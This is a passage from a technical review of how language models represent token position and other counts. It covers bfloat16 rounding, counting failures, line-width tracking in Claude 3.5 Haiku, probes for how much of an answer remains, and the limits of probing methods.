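
Computers store such values with limited precision. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits, so neighbouring numbers are roughly 0.4–0.8% apart whatever their size. Once 1/t changes by less than this, some neighbouring tokens round to the same number. The first pair to do so is the 190th and 191st, and the groups then grow:

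| Token | Change in 1/t to the next token | Tokens that share one bfloat16 number |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | about 8 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | about 48 |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | about 600 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | about 7,500 |

Near the 100,000th token, a gap of 0.4–0.8% amounts to 400–800 tokens. Storing t itself is no better, because bfloat16 can represent every whole number only up to 256, and near 100,000 its values are 512 apart. Storing the logarithm of t is much worse, because over 6,000 tokens share each value at that distance. In a 32-bit format, by contrast, 1/t would have a different value for each token until past the eight millionth.

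In a real hidden state, the counter may also have to share its coordinate with other information. If the coordinate already contains the value 1, adding 1/t in bfloat16 has no effect from the 256th token on, because the sum rounds back to 1. A strong attention sink would make the signal larger and harder for other information to obscure, but not more precise. With a sink that weighs as much as 1,000 ordinary tokens, about 16 neighbouring tokens near the 1,000th have the same share of attention in bfloat16, twice as many as with 1/t.

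### What a whole vector can hold

These limits apply to one stored number, and a hidden state has hundreds or thousands. Two bfloat16 numbers are enough for an exact index up to 65,535 if the text is divided into blocks of 256 tokens, with one number storing the block number and the other storing the position within the block. Averaging many imprecise estimates can also improve precision. If 100 coordinates contain 1/t at slightly different scales, so that their rounding errors are unrelated, averaging the 100 estimates of t would reduce the typical rounding error near the 100,000th token from about 170 tokens to about 17.

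However, the model has to compute a precise position before it can store one. Unlike GPT-2, which has a position table, a model with only a causal mask would have to work out a token's place within a block of 256 from averages that barely change from one token to the next.

The shrinking variance in Chi and colleagues' untrained network has another limit as a position signal, whatever the number format. Even if a probe could see the attention output by itself, it would have to estimate the variance from the coordinates of one vector, and with 768 independent coordinates the estimate is typically off by about 5%. Because the variance at position m is proportional to 1/m, the estimated position is also off by about 5%, which is five tokens at the 100th position and 5,000 at the 100,000th. Chi and colleagues warn that inferring the positions of later tokens in extremely long inputs may be difficult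 for models without positional encodings.

### Rounding in a RoPE model

A model's positional precision in practice depends on the software that runs it. In *When Precision Meets Position*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe an implementation of RoPE that rotates queries and keys in 32-bit precision but converts them to bfloat16 before computing their dot products. To test whether the rounding matters, they added the same constant to every position index in LLaMA-2-7B without changing the text or the causal mask. In exact arithmetic, such a shift leaves every RoPE score unchanged.

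The attention weights did change in bfloat16, but not when Wang and colleagues ran the same model in 32-bit precision. Most of the change came from attention to the first token, whose scores changed more as the texts grew from 64 to 8,192 tokens.

Rounding therefore makes RoPE depend slightly on absolute position. A probe may be unable to recover the index from this dependence, since rounding errors can vary irregularly with position, but it may still affect training. Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on 128,000-token sequences that each contained several documents, with attention confined to each document. Restarting the position index at every document improved the model's results on long inputs, although in theory it should make no difference. They suspect that RoPE works partly as an absolute encoding in bfloat16, but say that this needs further research.

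### Counting identical items

A text that repeats one item is an especially hard case, because the values that attention averages are nearly all the same. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) compares a sequence with a copy that repeats its last token once more, and proves that their final hidden states become arbitrarily similar as the sequences grow. When the difference falls below the precision of the number format, the model can't give different answers for the two sequences, so it can't count both correctly.

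The proof assumes that the effect of positional encoding fades to zero with distance, which is not strictly true of RoPE. But Barbero and colleagues also measured the difference between hidden states in Gemma 7B, which uses RoPE, and found that it fell close to machine precision at about 50 repeated digits. The difference shrank more slowly with random digits, and in a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the hidden states distinct. Ordinary text varies far more than a string of ones, so it should also delay the collapse.

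They also tested Gemini 1.5 on counting. Its errors grew quickly with the length of the sequence, and its most common answer by far was 100. In another test, they asked it for the last digit of a string of ones that ended in a single zero, and it began to answer "one" when the string reached about 300 digits. It did much better when the zero came first and they asked for the first digit. A distinctive token at the start, such as BOS, may remain detectable in longer sequences than one at the end.

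Newer models still lose count at lengths far below their context windows. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count identical items in a string and measured the length beyond which most answers were no longer exact. The median limit was 50 items and the maximum was 627. For the median model, the limit is about 0.045% of the context window. Between the oldest and newest models, the median limit rose 1.6-fold while context windows grew about 80-fold.

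Rounding probably isn't the main cause of these failures. Capacities differ by two orders of magnitude between models, and one model's capacity fell from 89 to 19 when Dai and Fan separated the items with section signs instead of commas. The errors also don't look like rounding, which would lose a number's last digits first. Most of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors beyond its capacity were exactly 100 too low, so the last digits were correct. Because this model reasons before it answers, the error may have occurred in its written reasoning rather than in a stored count.

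Dai and Fan also trained linear probes to read the count from the last token of the prompt in six open-weight models with 20–120 billion parameters. If every item takes the same number of tokens, the count determines the last token's position, so these are in effect position probes, though on very artificial text. In early layers, the rounded prediction was exactly right 69–96% of the time. By the last layer, accuracy had dropped by 20–50 percentage points.

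On sequences too long for the models to count, the probes' early-layer predictions kept rising with the true count, but too slowly. The slope was 0.3–0.5 of its earlier value in five models and 0.06 in the sixth. A signal that flattens like 1/t would produce this pattern, but so would many others. The last-layer predictions fell as the true count rose.

### Tested lengths and current context windows

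Probes have also failed at a particular length on varied text, because of the model's training rather than the number format. In *SWAN-GPT*, Puvvada, Ladhak and colleagues (2025) trained a NoPE model on 1,024-token sequences and tested position probes on sequences of 2,048. They trained separate probes on tokens from different parts of the sequence, and the predictions of all of them were good up to the 1,024th token and useless after it. If the signal had merely become too fine to read, the predictions would more likely have got worse gradually.

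Attention also changed at the trained length. Within that length, the model's sixth layer attended most to the nearest tokens, but on longer inputs it spread its attention almost evenly over the previous 256 tokens. A NoPE model trained on longer sequences might therefore keep a readable position signal for longer. *SWAN-GPT* reports the probe results only as plots, without giving an error in tokens.

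In *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found a coarser signal in several models, including the RoPE models LLaMA-2 and Mistral. In most layers, some coordinates of the hidden state rise or fall steadily with position. They averaged hidden states over 2,000 random strings of length 1,000, left out the first 30 tokens and smoothed the rest over 100 tokens. That much averaging can reduce unrelated noise by a factor of more than 400, so a trend that shows up in the average may be too weak to see in a single token. Still, a probe could combine many weak trends to distinguish early tokens from late ones.

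The main input lengths in these and earlier experiments are tiny compared with the windows of current models:

| Measurement | Tokens | Share of a 256,000-token window | Share of a million-token window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruscio and colleagues, attention scores | 256 | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Chi and colleagues, ReLU probe | 512 | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| Yu and colleagues, single coordinates | 1,000 | 0.4% | 0.1% |
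| Haviv and colleagues, ReLU probe | 1,024 | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Puvvada and colleagues, position probes | 2,048 | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Dong and colleagues, positional vectors | 2,048 | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The longest inputs in the table are about 2,048 tokens, which is the window *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives for GPT-3. Dong and colleagues computed positional vectors on texts of 8,192 tokens, but for models trained on a quarter of that length. Many frontier models now have windows of about 256,000 tokens or more, according to *You don't need long context* (2026). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 200,000 to one million for Claude. Kimi K3 accepts one million and Llama 4 Scout ten million.

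We found no published probe of absolute position on inputs of 32,000 tokens or more, and measurements on shorter inputs don't establish what the result would be. Developers often train a model on longer texts in stages, as Meta did when it extended Llama 3.1's context window from 8,000 tokens to 64,000 and then 128,000. This training could extend the position signal too.

Some results suggest that the signal would be weak in long contexts. If the effect of absolute position on attention scores kept shrinking with length at the rate that Ruscio and colleagues measured on short texts, about 2.5% of it would remain at 100,000 tokens. The effect was about the same in Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters, so larger models don't seem to compensate. For models without positional encodings, *TRA* (2025) attributes failures at copying longer inputs to dilution of the first token's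 signal, but infers the dilution from the failures instead of measuring it.

A model may be able to handle long texts without tracking its absolute position, so good performance on them is poor evidence that it does. Puvvada and colleagues could recover little position information from SWAN, their hybrid of NoPE and sliding-window layers. Yet after they rescaled its attention scores, a SWAN model trained on sequences of about 1,000 tokens maintained stable perplexity on 32,000-token passages from books.

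### How much precision does a task need?

To give a token's exact index in a window of one million, a model has to distinguish a million possibilities, which takes about 20 binary digits. One bfloat16 number has only eight significant binary digits, so the model would have to combine several coordinates without being off by even one token. No published measurements suggest that models do this on ordinary text.

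Estimating the position to the nearest tenth of the window is far easier, since the error can be as large as 50,000 tokens. A probe with an R² of 0.97 has a typical error of about that size. Rounding alone would not prevent a single 1/t counter from achieving this, because near the end of the window it gives the same value to only about 7,500 neighboring positions. But the counter's value there is about one millionth, which other information in the hidden state could hide.

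To express its position as a fraction of its window, the model also needs to know the window's size, which a count of earlier tokens doesn't provide. *Context Language Models* (2026) asked three models how many tokens were in prompts of different lengths. Their estimates clustered at certain values and became more accurate when the prompt contained a token count partway through. These estimates could come from clues in the text, so they don't show how precise the internal signal is.

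Distinguishing early tokens from late ones takes only one bit. The probe that Adler and colleagues trained on five GPT-2 heads had an R² of about 0.67. If its errors were normally distributed, it would place a token in the correct half of the range about 84% of the time. The difficulty depends on where "late" begins. A 1/t counter falls from 1 to 0.001 over the first 1,000 tokens, but only from 0.000002 to 0.000001 between the middle and the end of a million-token window.

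## Do models track other counts, such as characters in a line or tokens left in an answer?

Language models do track other counts. The best understood is Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku's count of the characters since the last line break. When researchers changed this count inside the model without changing the text, the model broke lines in different places. Activations also contain information about a word's position in its sentence and how much of an answer remains, but there is less evidence that models use this information.

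### Which word does a token end?

GPT-2's tokenizer keeps "help" as one token but splits "alpaca" into three, so the seventh word of a sentence can end at different token positions. In *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, Neel Nanda tested whether GPT-2 small represents word position as well as token position. Each prompt had the same opening of about 19 tokens, followed by seven random words of one to three tokens each. Nanda trained a linear probe to predict which of the seven words a token ended, using the hidden state at that token after layer 3. The random words in the test prompts did not appear in the training prompts.

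The probe's overall accuracy, which Nanda did not record, would be hard to interpret because word number and token position are correlated. With words of these lengths, a probe that used only the token position could be right about 55% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. Comparing different words that end at the same token position is more informative. For example, the fourth token after the opening ends the second word if a one-token word comes before a three-token word, but it ends the third word if two one-token words come before a two-token word. The second word is three times as likely to end there as the third, yet the probe was mostly correct in both cases.

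Nanda warns that the probe may have used a simpler clue. In these prompts, the first token of each word includes the space before it. If a word's last token begins with a space, the word is one token long, which makes a higher word number more likely at a given position. But this can't explain the result at the fourth token, where the second word is the more likely answer however long the last word is, so the hidden state must also contain some information about where earlier words began.

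The probe did much worse on later words, though still clearly better than random guessing. Nanda suspects that attention heads count from a nearby landmark, such as a full stop or a line break. In his example, a head gives the landmark a score of 3, each token that begins a word a score of 1, and all other tokens no attention. After n words, the share of attention that goes to the words is

n / (n + 7.4)

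This share rises by 0.094 between the first word and the second, by 0.038 between the sixth and the seventh, and by only 0.01 between the 20th and the 21st. A model that counts this way might represent a word as the third in the fifth sentence, but not as word 98 of the document. Nanda describes the work as a few hours of rough experiments and did not test whether GPT-2 uses the word number.

### The line-breaking task

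Emails, source code and court rulings often have a maximum line width. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts the line breaks in such text. In the paper's main example, lines have at most 50 characters, and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which uses 42 and leaves eight. The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten with the space before it and the full stop after it, so the model should predict a line break. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which fits.

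To predict a line break, the model has to count the characters in the current line, infer the line width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of the word it would produce next. The input contains none of these numbers, nor the character count of each token. Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku predicted the line breaks with high probability by the third line.

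### A curved code for characters

A linear probe applied after the model's second layer predicted the number of characters since the last line break very accurately (R² = 0.985). Another set of probes, which treated each count from 1 to 150 as a separate category, had a typical error of five characters, about the length of one token.

Gurnee and colleagues point out that this success doesn't mean the count lies along a straight line. They averaged the hidden states for each of the 150 counts, much as Dong and colleagues did for token positions. Six directions captured 95% of the variance between these averages, and in those directions the counts form a twisting curve. In the first three, the curve resembles a helix, as GPT-2's position table does.

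Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a way to keep the vectors for neighbouring counts apart without making the vectors for high counts much longer. Readers of Yedidia's post explained GPT-2's helix in much the same way.

The same code also appears as a set of ten features. To find features, researchers train a separate network to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary, which in this case had 10 million entries. Each of the ten features is active over a range of character counts, such as roughly 35–55 for one and 45–65 for another. The ranges overlap, and they get wider as the count rises. For most counts, two or three features are active, and their relative strengths give a finer estimate than any one of them. If one feature peaked at 45 and the next at 55, equal activity in both would indicate about 50.

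Dictionaries of different sizes produced features with very similar ranges, so the ten features probably don't result from the choice of one particular dictionary. These ten features reconstruct the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

### How attention heads count characters

The model builds most of the count in its first two layers, mainly with attention heads that use the last line break as a landmark. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified head that starts with all its attention on the line break and moves 5% of the total to each new token. After ten tokens, the line break has 50% of the attention, and after 20 it has none. If the line break contributes nothing to the output and each token contributes in proportion to its length, the output grows with the number of characters.

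This resembles the BOS counter from the proof by Kazemnejad and colleagues, but this one restarts at every line, and each token changes the attention by the same amount, whereas the steps of a 1/t counter keep shrinking. However, this head can't count beyond 20 tokens.

Haiku gets around the limit by using several heads that cover different ranges. One head in the first layer attends to the line break for about four tokens, then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight tokens. While it attends to the line break, it adds evidence for counts of 5–20 characters and against counts of 30–80. After that, its default estimate is about 40 characters, which it adjusts downwards if the recent tokens are short and upwards if they are long. Five heads in the first layer together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers raise this to 0.97.

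The head therefore starts with a rough count of tokens, multiplies it by their average length, and then corrects the result. A model could count tokens with the same kind of mechanism, without the correction for length.

### Comparing the count with the line width

The model represents the line width at the line-break tokens, using a similar set of features that respond to the number of characters between one break and the next. To detect that a line is nearly full, it has to compare this width with the current character count. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads do this by rotating one curve relative to the other.

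A circle shows how it works. Suppose that the model stores a count i at angle iθ and a width k at angle kθ, and that a head's query matrix rotates the count forward by r steps. The attention score is then

cos((k − i − r)θ)

With r = 5, the score is highest when five characters remain, regardless of the width. If the count and the width were single numbers, the dot product would only multiply them, and their product does not peak where the two are nearly equal.

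In the residual stream, the directions for counts and widths are only weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Gurnee and colleagues found that after the boundary head's matrices are applied, the similarity is close to 1 when the count is slightly below the width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

One boundary head is not enough to determine how many characters are left, because its output is about the same for 5 as for 17. Haiku uses sets of about three such heads, each with a different rotation. Their combined output lies on a two-dimensional curve that separates all the relevant values.

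The model then has to determine whether the next word fits. About 90% of the way through the network, it represents the characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a single flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. On real text, a classifier with this boundary had an AUC of 0.91, meaning it scored a random token before a line break higher than a random other token 91% of the time. Some features near this stage raise the probability of a line break when the predicted word is too long, and others lower it when the word just fits.

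### Changing the count

Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by removing the directions that contain the character count from one early layer. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random directions. Removing the count directions sharply increased the model's loss when the next token was a line break, but hardly changed it otherwise. The model therefore needs something in these directions to predict line breaks, but the test doesn't show that it uses them as a count.

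The next experiment tested this more directly. At the end of the "aluminum" line, where the true count is 42, they replaced the average activation for that count with the average for another count c:

new activation = old activation − average for 42 + average for c

They did this in three adjacent early layers, adjusted the token before the last one to match, and left the text unchanged. Altering only the six directions of the curve changed whether the model predicted a line break. A similar replacement worked for the number of characters remaining. Both tests used a single prompt, but together with the removal experiments they are strong evidence that the model uses the count.

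Gurnee and colleagues also disrupted the count by inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line's length. Some counting heads then attended to "@@" as well as to the previous line break, and the model no longer favoured a line break. In files that record changes to code, "@@" separates a header from the text that follows, so it makes sense to start counting characters there instead of at the line break. The researchers then tried 180 two-character strings. Most reduced the probability of a line break somewhat, from 0.79, but left a line break as the top prediction. The few that disrupted the prediction badly were mostly code symbols or delimiters, and many of these also drew attention away from the previous line break.

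Gurnee and colleagues began with probes and interventions, but made little progress toward this explanation because they were looking for the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of token position and line width. A probe can predict such a mixture from its separate parts even if the model never combines them. Similarly, a probe for absolute position could combine many partial clues into an index that the model itself doesn't compute.

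Gurnee and colleagues also found features for the row and column numbers of cells in tables. Probes for these numbers showed a curved structure similar to that of the character count, but the team did not intervene on these features, so it is unclear how the model uses them.

### Line breaks in open models

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), the technology company T-Tech looked for the same structure in models with public weights. It wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model's top prediction contained a line break where one was due. It then trained linear probes at every layer to predict the number of characters since the last break.

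| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best probe R² | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20%, depending on size | 0.36 | 6 |
| Pythia-160m | 36% | 0.74 | 3 |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 0.72 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.87 | 11 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64–75% across the Gemma-3 family | 0.49 | 18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | not reported | 0.79 | 5 |

Size alone doesn't explain the differences. GPT-2 XL predicted 20% of the line breaks, while the much smaller Pythia-410m predicted 64%. T-Tech suspects that the training data matters more, especially how much wrapped text it contains. That is plausible, but the model families also differ in tokenizer and architecture, and T-Tech did not vary the data while holding those fixed.

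The signal was usually clearest in layers 3 to 6. Unlike in Haiku, it was never clearest in the first two layers. In every model except GPT-2, three directions accounted for at least 94% of the variance between the average hidden states for different counts. In Llama, Qwen and Gemma-2-9B, these averages form a curve that makes about one full turn over the 150 characters of a line. Every line had the same maximum width, so this doesn't show whether the curve would stretch or shrink for other widths.

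The probes are also less precise than the one on Haiku. If counts are spread evenly from 0 to 150, the best R², 0.87, corresponds to a typical error of about 16 characters, or three to four tokens. Counting tokens since the last line break could predict the character count as accurately or better. If token lengths typically differ from their average by 2.5 characters, multiplying the number of tokens by that average would give a typical error of about ten characters. So the open models may count characters, but the probe results would fit a rough count of tokens in the line equally well.

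A good probe score also does not guarantee good line breaks. Probes on Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m have almost the same R², but the larger model predicts nearly twice as many breaks correctly. The smaller one may fail at a later step, such as inferring the line width or comparing it with the count. T-Tech made no interventions, so its results show where the information can be read but not whether the models use it.

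### How much of an answer is left?

A model could also track the length of its own output. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict this length in Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B. Five of their seven datasets consist of ordinary questions, from school mathematics to trivia. The other two are synthetic tasks in which the model counts up or down between zero and a given number.

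Unlike a token's position, the number of tokens left in an answer depends on words the model hasn't generated yet. Merzouk and colleagues had Llama answer each question in the GSM8K school-mathematics test set ten times, with some randomness. The length of an answer typically differed by about 35 tokens from the median of the other nine. Even a perfect reading of the hidden state before the answer begins could therefore give only a forecast of the length.

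The number of tokens left in an answer also differs from the room left in the context window, which depends on the current position and the window's size. A model near the start of a large window may be one token from the end of its answer.

The first probe predicted the total length of the answer from the last token of the prompt. On the ordinary questions, its average error was 0.57–0.88 times that of a baseline that always predicted the median length. For Llama on GSM8K, the probe was off by 42 tokens and the baseline by 59. Predictions from the length and wording of the question alone were off by about 50, so the hidden state contains information about the answer's length beyond what those features provide. The probe can't be improved much further because answers vary randomly.

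A second probe predicted the number of tokens remaining at every point in the answer. Part of this is easy, because the number generally falls by one with every token. To allow for that, Merzouk and colleagues compared the probe with a countdown that takes the predicted length at the end of the prompt and subtracts one for each token the model generates. The table gives the error of each, divided by that of the median baseline:

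| Dataset | Llama: countdown / probe | Olmo: countdown / probe | Mistral: countdown / probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.63 / 0.52 | 0.76 / 0.62 | 0.90 / 0.73 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.82 / 0.73 | 0.74 / 0.69 | 0.82 / 0.76 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 0.71 / 0.72 | 0.69 / 0.72 | 0.82 / 0.81 |
| OpenThoughts (long reasoning) | 0.69 / 0.70 | 0.88 / 0.89 | 0.88 / 0.74 |
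| TriviaQA (short facts) | 1.00 / 0.82 | 0.93 / 0.77 | not tested |

The probe did better in ten of these 14 cases, and in 13 of 20 when the synthetic tasks are included. When it does better, the hidden states contain information about the remaining length beyond the first forecast and the token count. But the improvement is often modest. For Llama on GSM8K, for example, the countdown already provides about three quarters of the probe's advantage over the baseline.

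The probe's error on the synthetic tasks was much lower, at 0.04–0.35 times the baseline. This is less impressive because the text can already show the remaining length, as when a model counting down to zero has just written "57".

A probe trained on one dataset often failed on another. A Llama probe trained on GSM8K was worse on the OpenThoughts problems than always predicting their median, and one trained on OpenThoughts was much worse than the median on GSM8K. These probes may therefore rely partly on signs of progress specific to a type of problem, rather than on one general signal for the amount left. The results also exclude answers that reached the 1,024-token limit, which were more than 30% of Llama's answers on OpenThoughts.

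The forecast of remaining length seems to form later in the network than the character count. In Qwen3-4B, the probe's error was high in early layers, fell through the middle third and then stayed about level, but probes for absolute position have generally lost accuracy in the last layers. A model may need to keep an estimate of the remaining length in its last layers to determine when to stop, but Merzouk and colleagues didn't test this.

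### When the forecast changes

If a model finds a mistake in its answer, the remaining length should increase. Merzouk and colleagues looked for this at the word "Wait" in Qwen3-4B's answers to GSM8K. Across 55 occurrences, the probe's prediction of remaining length rose by an average of 73 tokens from one token to the next, while at comparable points in other answers it fell by 0.7. Of nearly 8,000 different tokens, "Wait" produced the largest average increase.

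The jump could reflect a revised forecast, but the probe may also have learned a simple association between the word "Wait" and having many tokens left. The comparison tokens were at similar places in answers with similar errors, but they were not "Wait". Also, 53 of the 55 cases came from the quarter of answers on which the probe was least accurate. In one example, its prediction rose from 71 tokens to 277, when the true number was about 800. Comparing cases in which "Wait" leads to a long correction with cases in which it doesn't could separate the two explanations.

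Merzouk and colleagues also tried to change the length of Llama's answers to GSM8K by adding the probe's direction to the hidden states at every token. At layer 24, moderate pushes changed the average length steadily, from 155 tokens with a push towards shorter answers to 283 with an equally strong push towards longer ones. The average without intervention was 227. When the push towards longer answers was 50% stronger, 58% of answers ran to the 1,024-token limit. Results at layers 8 and 16 were irregular. A small push towards longer answers made them shorter at layer 8, while the same push at layer 16 made two thirds of them run to the limit.

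Adding the direction can therefore change an answer's length, but this doesn't show that the model normally uses the forecast. Merzouk and colleagues chose layer 24 after seeing the results. They didn't compare the effect with that of random directions or check whether the shorter and longer answers were still correct.

*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) did check accuracy in a similar experiment, which steered models towards or away from the hidden states that accompany the end of their reasoning. Weak steering changed the length of the reasoning but altered accuracy by only about one percentage point. Strong steering made the models repeat themselves in loops, so the extra length no longer came from additional reasoning.

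Other results suggest that models store a target length when a prompt supplies one. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) found individual units in the second layer's attention output that became more active when a prompt specified a length. Scaling these units changed the length of the generated text. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) compared prompts that state a length, such as "Write a k-word sentence", with prompts that imply one by giving a text whose length the model has to match. The activations were most similar when the two lengths agreed, so the models seem to store stated and implied lengths in a similar way. A target length is easier to interpret than a forecast made without one, because the prompt fixes the correct value.

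### When do models form usable counts?

The character count is worth learning because it helps a model predict the newline, which occurs in every line of wrapped text. The count also restarts at each line break, so its starting point is always nearby and it rarely needs to go much beyond 100. Nanda's word probe fits this pattern, since it worked best near the start of the sentence.

Absolute position has few of these advantages. Its landmark is the first token, which may be 100,000 tokens back, and the exact index seldom helps to predict the next word. The 5,000th token of a context can be in the middle of a recipe or a legal argument, and when developers pack several documents into one training sequence, the index doesn't show how far into its document a token is. A reasonable hypothesis is therefore that models count precisely when doing so improves prediction and a landmark is near, and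 otherwise track absolute position only roughly or not at all.

The hypothesis concerns counts that a model learns to use. A probe could still read absolute position if the hypothesis is true, because the causal mask leaves traces of position even in an untrained network. GPT-2 small is a partial exception, since five of its heads write a second version of the position code and removing that version slightly increases the model's loss. But GPT-2 gets position from a table without having to compute it, so it doesn't show that a model would build a count from the mask alone.

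To give an exact answer, a model also needs more than the ability to accumulate a count. In Dai and Fan's experiments on strings of identical items, some models accumulated the count across the items and passed it to the last token only around the middle layers. Shifting the count signal changed the answer only at those layers. If a count isn't available at the right token and layer, it can't affect the answer, even if a probe can read it accurately elsewhere.

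No experiment has tested the hypothesis for absolute position by varying only how useful the count is. One could train identical models on the same text and, for some of them, insert a marker every 1,000 tokens counted from the start of the context. If only the models trained with markers developed a precise count, usefulness would be the likely reason. The small models that Zuo and colleagues trained to output a digit's index are a step in this direction, but they never had to count beyond nine.

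## Does the model use the position that a probe can read?

A probe can't show whether a model uses position, because it only reads the hidden states. Researchers have to change the position information and see whether the model's behavior changes. The most direct evidence comes from Yu and colleagues, who changed one coordinate in the hidden states of a few tokens in Mistral-7B and found that the model attended to those tokens much more. This suggests that position information can steer attention, but it doesn't show that the model consults an estimate of its own position.

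### Why position is almost always there

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that if a decoder's training starts from random weights, two different prompts have zero probability of giving it the same hidden state at the last token.

The proof treats the squared distance between the two hidden states as a function of the model's weights. This function is analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume. Some choice of weights gives the two prompts different hidden states, which rules out the first case. Random starting weights therefore fall outside the zero set with probability one, and gradient descent can't move them into it. Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the hidden states of 100,000 prompts in several models, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical.

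Being able to work out a token's position from its hidden state doesn't show that the model keeps track of position. The hidden state of the 500th token depends only on the first 500 tokens, so it is the same as the last token's hidden state in a prompt made up of just those 500 tokens. If no other prompt produces the same state, someone with a table of all possible prompts and their hidden states could look it up and find the position. They could use the same table to find out whether the 37th token was a comma, even if the model doesn't keep track of that comma.

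An exception is a text that repeats a single token, with no BOS token, in a model that doesn't add position vectors to the embeddings. The hidden states are then the same at every position. This is true even with RoPE, because RoPE changes the attention weights but not the values they average, which are identical. With a BOS token, the hidden states differ between positions, except where rounding removes the difference.

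The presence of position information is therefore unsurprising. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that the information is present even when a probe fails to read it. *Before the Choice* (2026) argues that probing should instead investigate how a model organises and potentially uses information from its input. For position, this means asking how simple a probe can be and still read it, and whether changing the position information has any effect on the model.

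Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered whole prompts from hidden states. At each position, their algorithm tries candidate tokens until the model reproduces the observed state. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 small without error. But the algorithm is given one hidden state per token, and therefore the token count, so its success doesn't show that position is easy to read from a single state.

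### When the probe does the work

If the hidden state contains the whole input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data can learn to compute almost anything from it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect when a probe does this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

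They tested this with parts of speech, such as noun and verb, in ELMo, an older language model. A linear probe was right 97.2% of the time on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the second learned the control task's arbitrary labels almost as well. With only 10 hidden units, it scored 97.2% on the real task and 80.6% on the control task.

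Selectivity also has limits. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that hidden states encode a property. But *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its method reached 74% on random labels, which would make it the least selective of the methods compared, although its other tests indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that hidden states can't contain the information a control task requires.

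Control tasks also need adapting for position. A part-of-speech probe can do well by memorising that "table" is usually a noun, but a position probe gains little from memorising words, since "the" can occur anywhere. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) has a control for numerical properties, which shuffles the correct values among the examples and trains the probe on the result. It then calculates

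error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task) / (error on the shuffled task)

When positions are shuffled, a probe can do no better on new texts than guess the midpoint, so the control error on 512-token inputs is about 128 tokens. A probe with an error of 32 tokens would then have an error reduction of 0.75. Error reduction makes results on inputs of different lengths easier to compare, but it uses the same midpoint baseline as before and doesn't show how much of the computation the probe performs.

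A more useful control is to train the same probe on the same network before the network is trained. Chi and colleagues could read position from an untrained network with a ReLU probe, so if a ReLU probe works on a trained model, that is not evidence that training produced a position signal. If the probe does much better on the trained network, or if a linear probe works only there, training has probably made position easier to read.

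### Position or content?

A probe may also estimate position from what the text says. Letters open with greetings and articles end with conclusions, so a probe trained on whole documents could do fairly well by recognising these parts.

Random tokens remove this clue, but they are unlike the model's training text and may make it behave unusually. Another remedy is to start excerpts at random points in documents, so that a conclusion can appear at the 50th token. Some correlation between content and position remains if the documents are short, because later tokens in an excerpt still tend to come from later in the document. A stricter test would put the same passage after different amounts of unrelated text and compare the hidden states of the same words at different positions.

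*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) had the reverse problem, because its probes could have scored well by reading position alone. They predicted whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would lead to a correct answer if transplanted into another run, and states from early in the reasoning succeeded more often. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes did better than this control, so they were reading something besides position. A study of position could instead shuffle the position labels only among occurrences of the same word, or among tokens from the same part of a document.

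Content probably doesn't explain the main results on RoPE models, because Ruscio and colleagues found nearly the same effect with random tokens in Llama, and Yu and colleagues looked for position signals in random strings.

### Information that the model doesn't need

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests whether a model uses a property by removing it from the hidden states and measuring how much worse the model predicts words. As a control, it removes the same number of random directions. Removing information about grammatical dependencies between words lowered word prediction accuracy by 87 percentage points. The model did not use phrase-boundary markers, although a probe could read them well.

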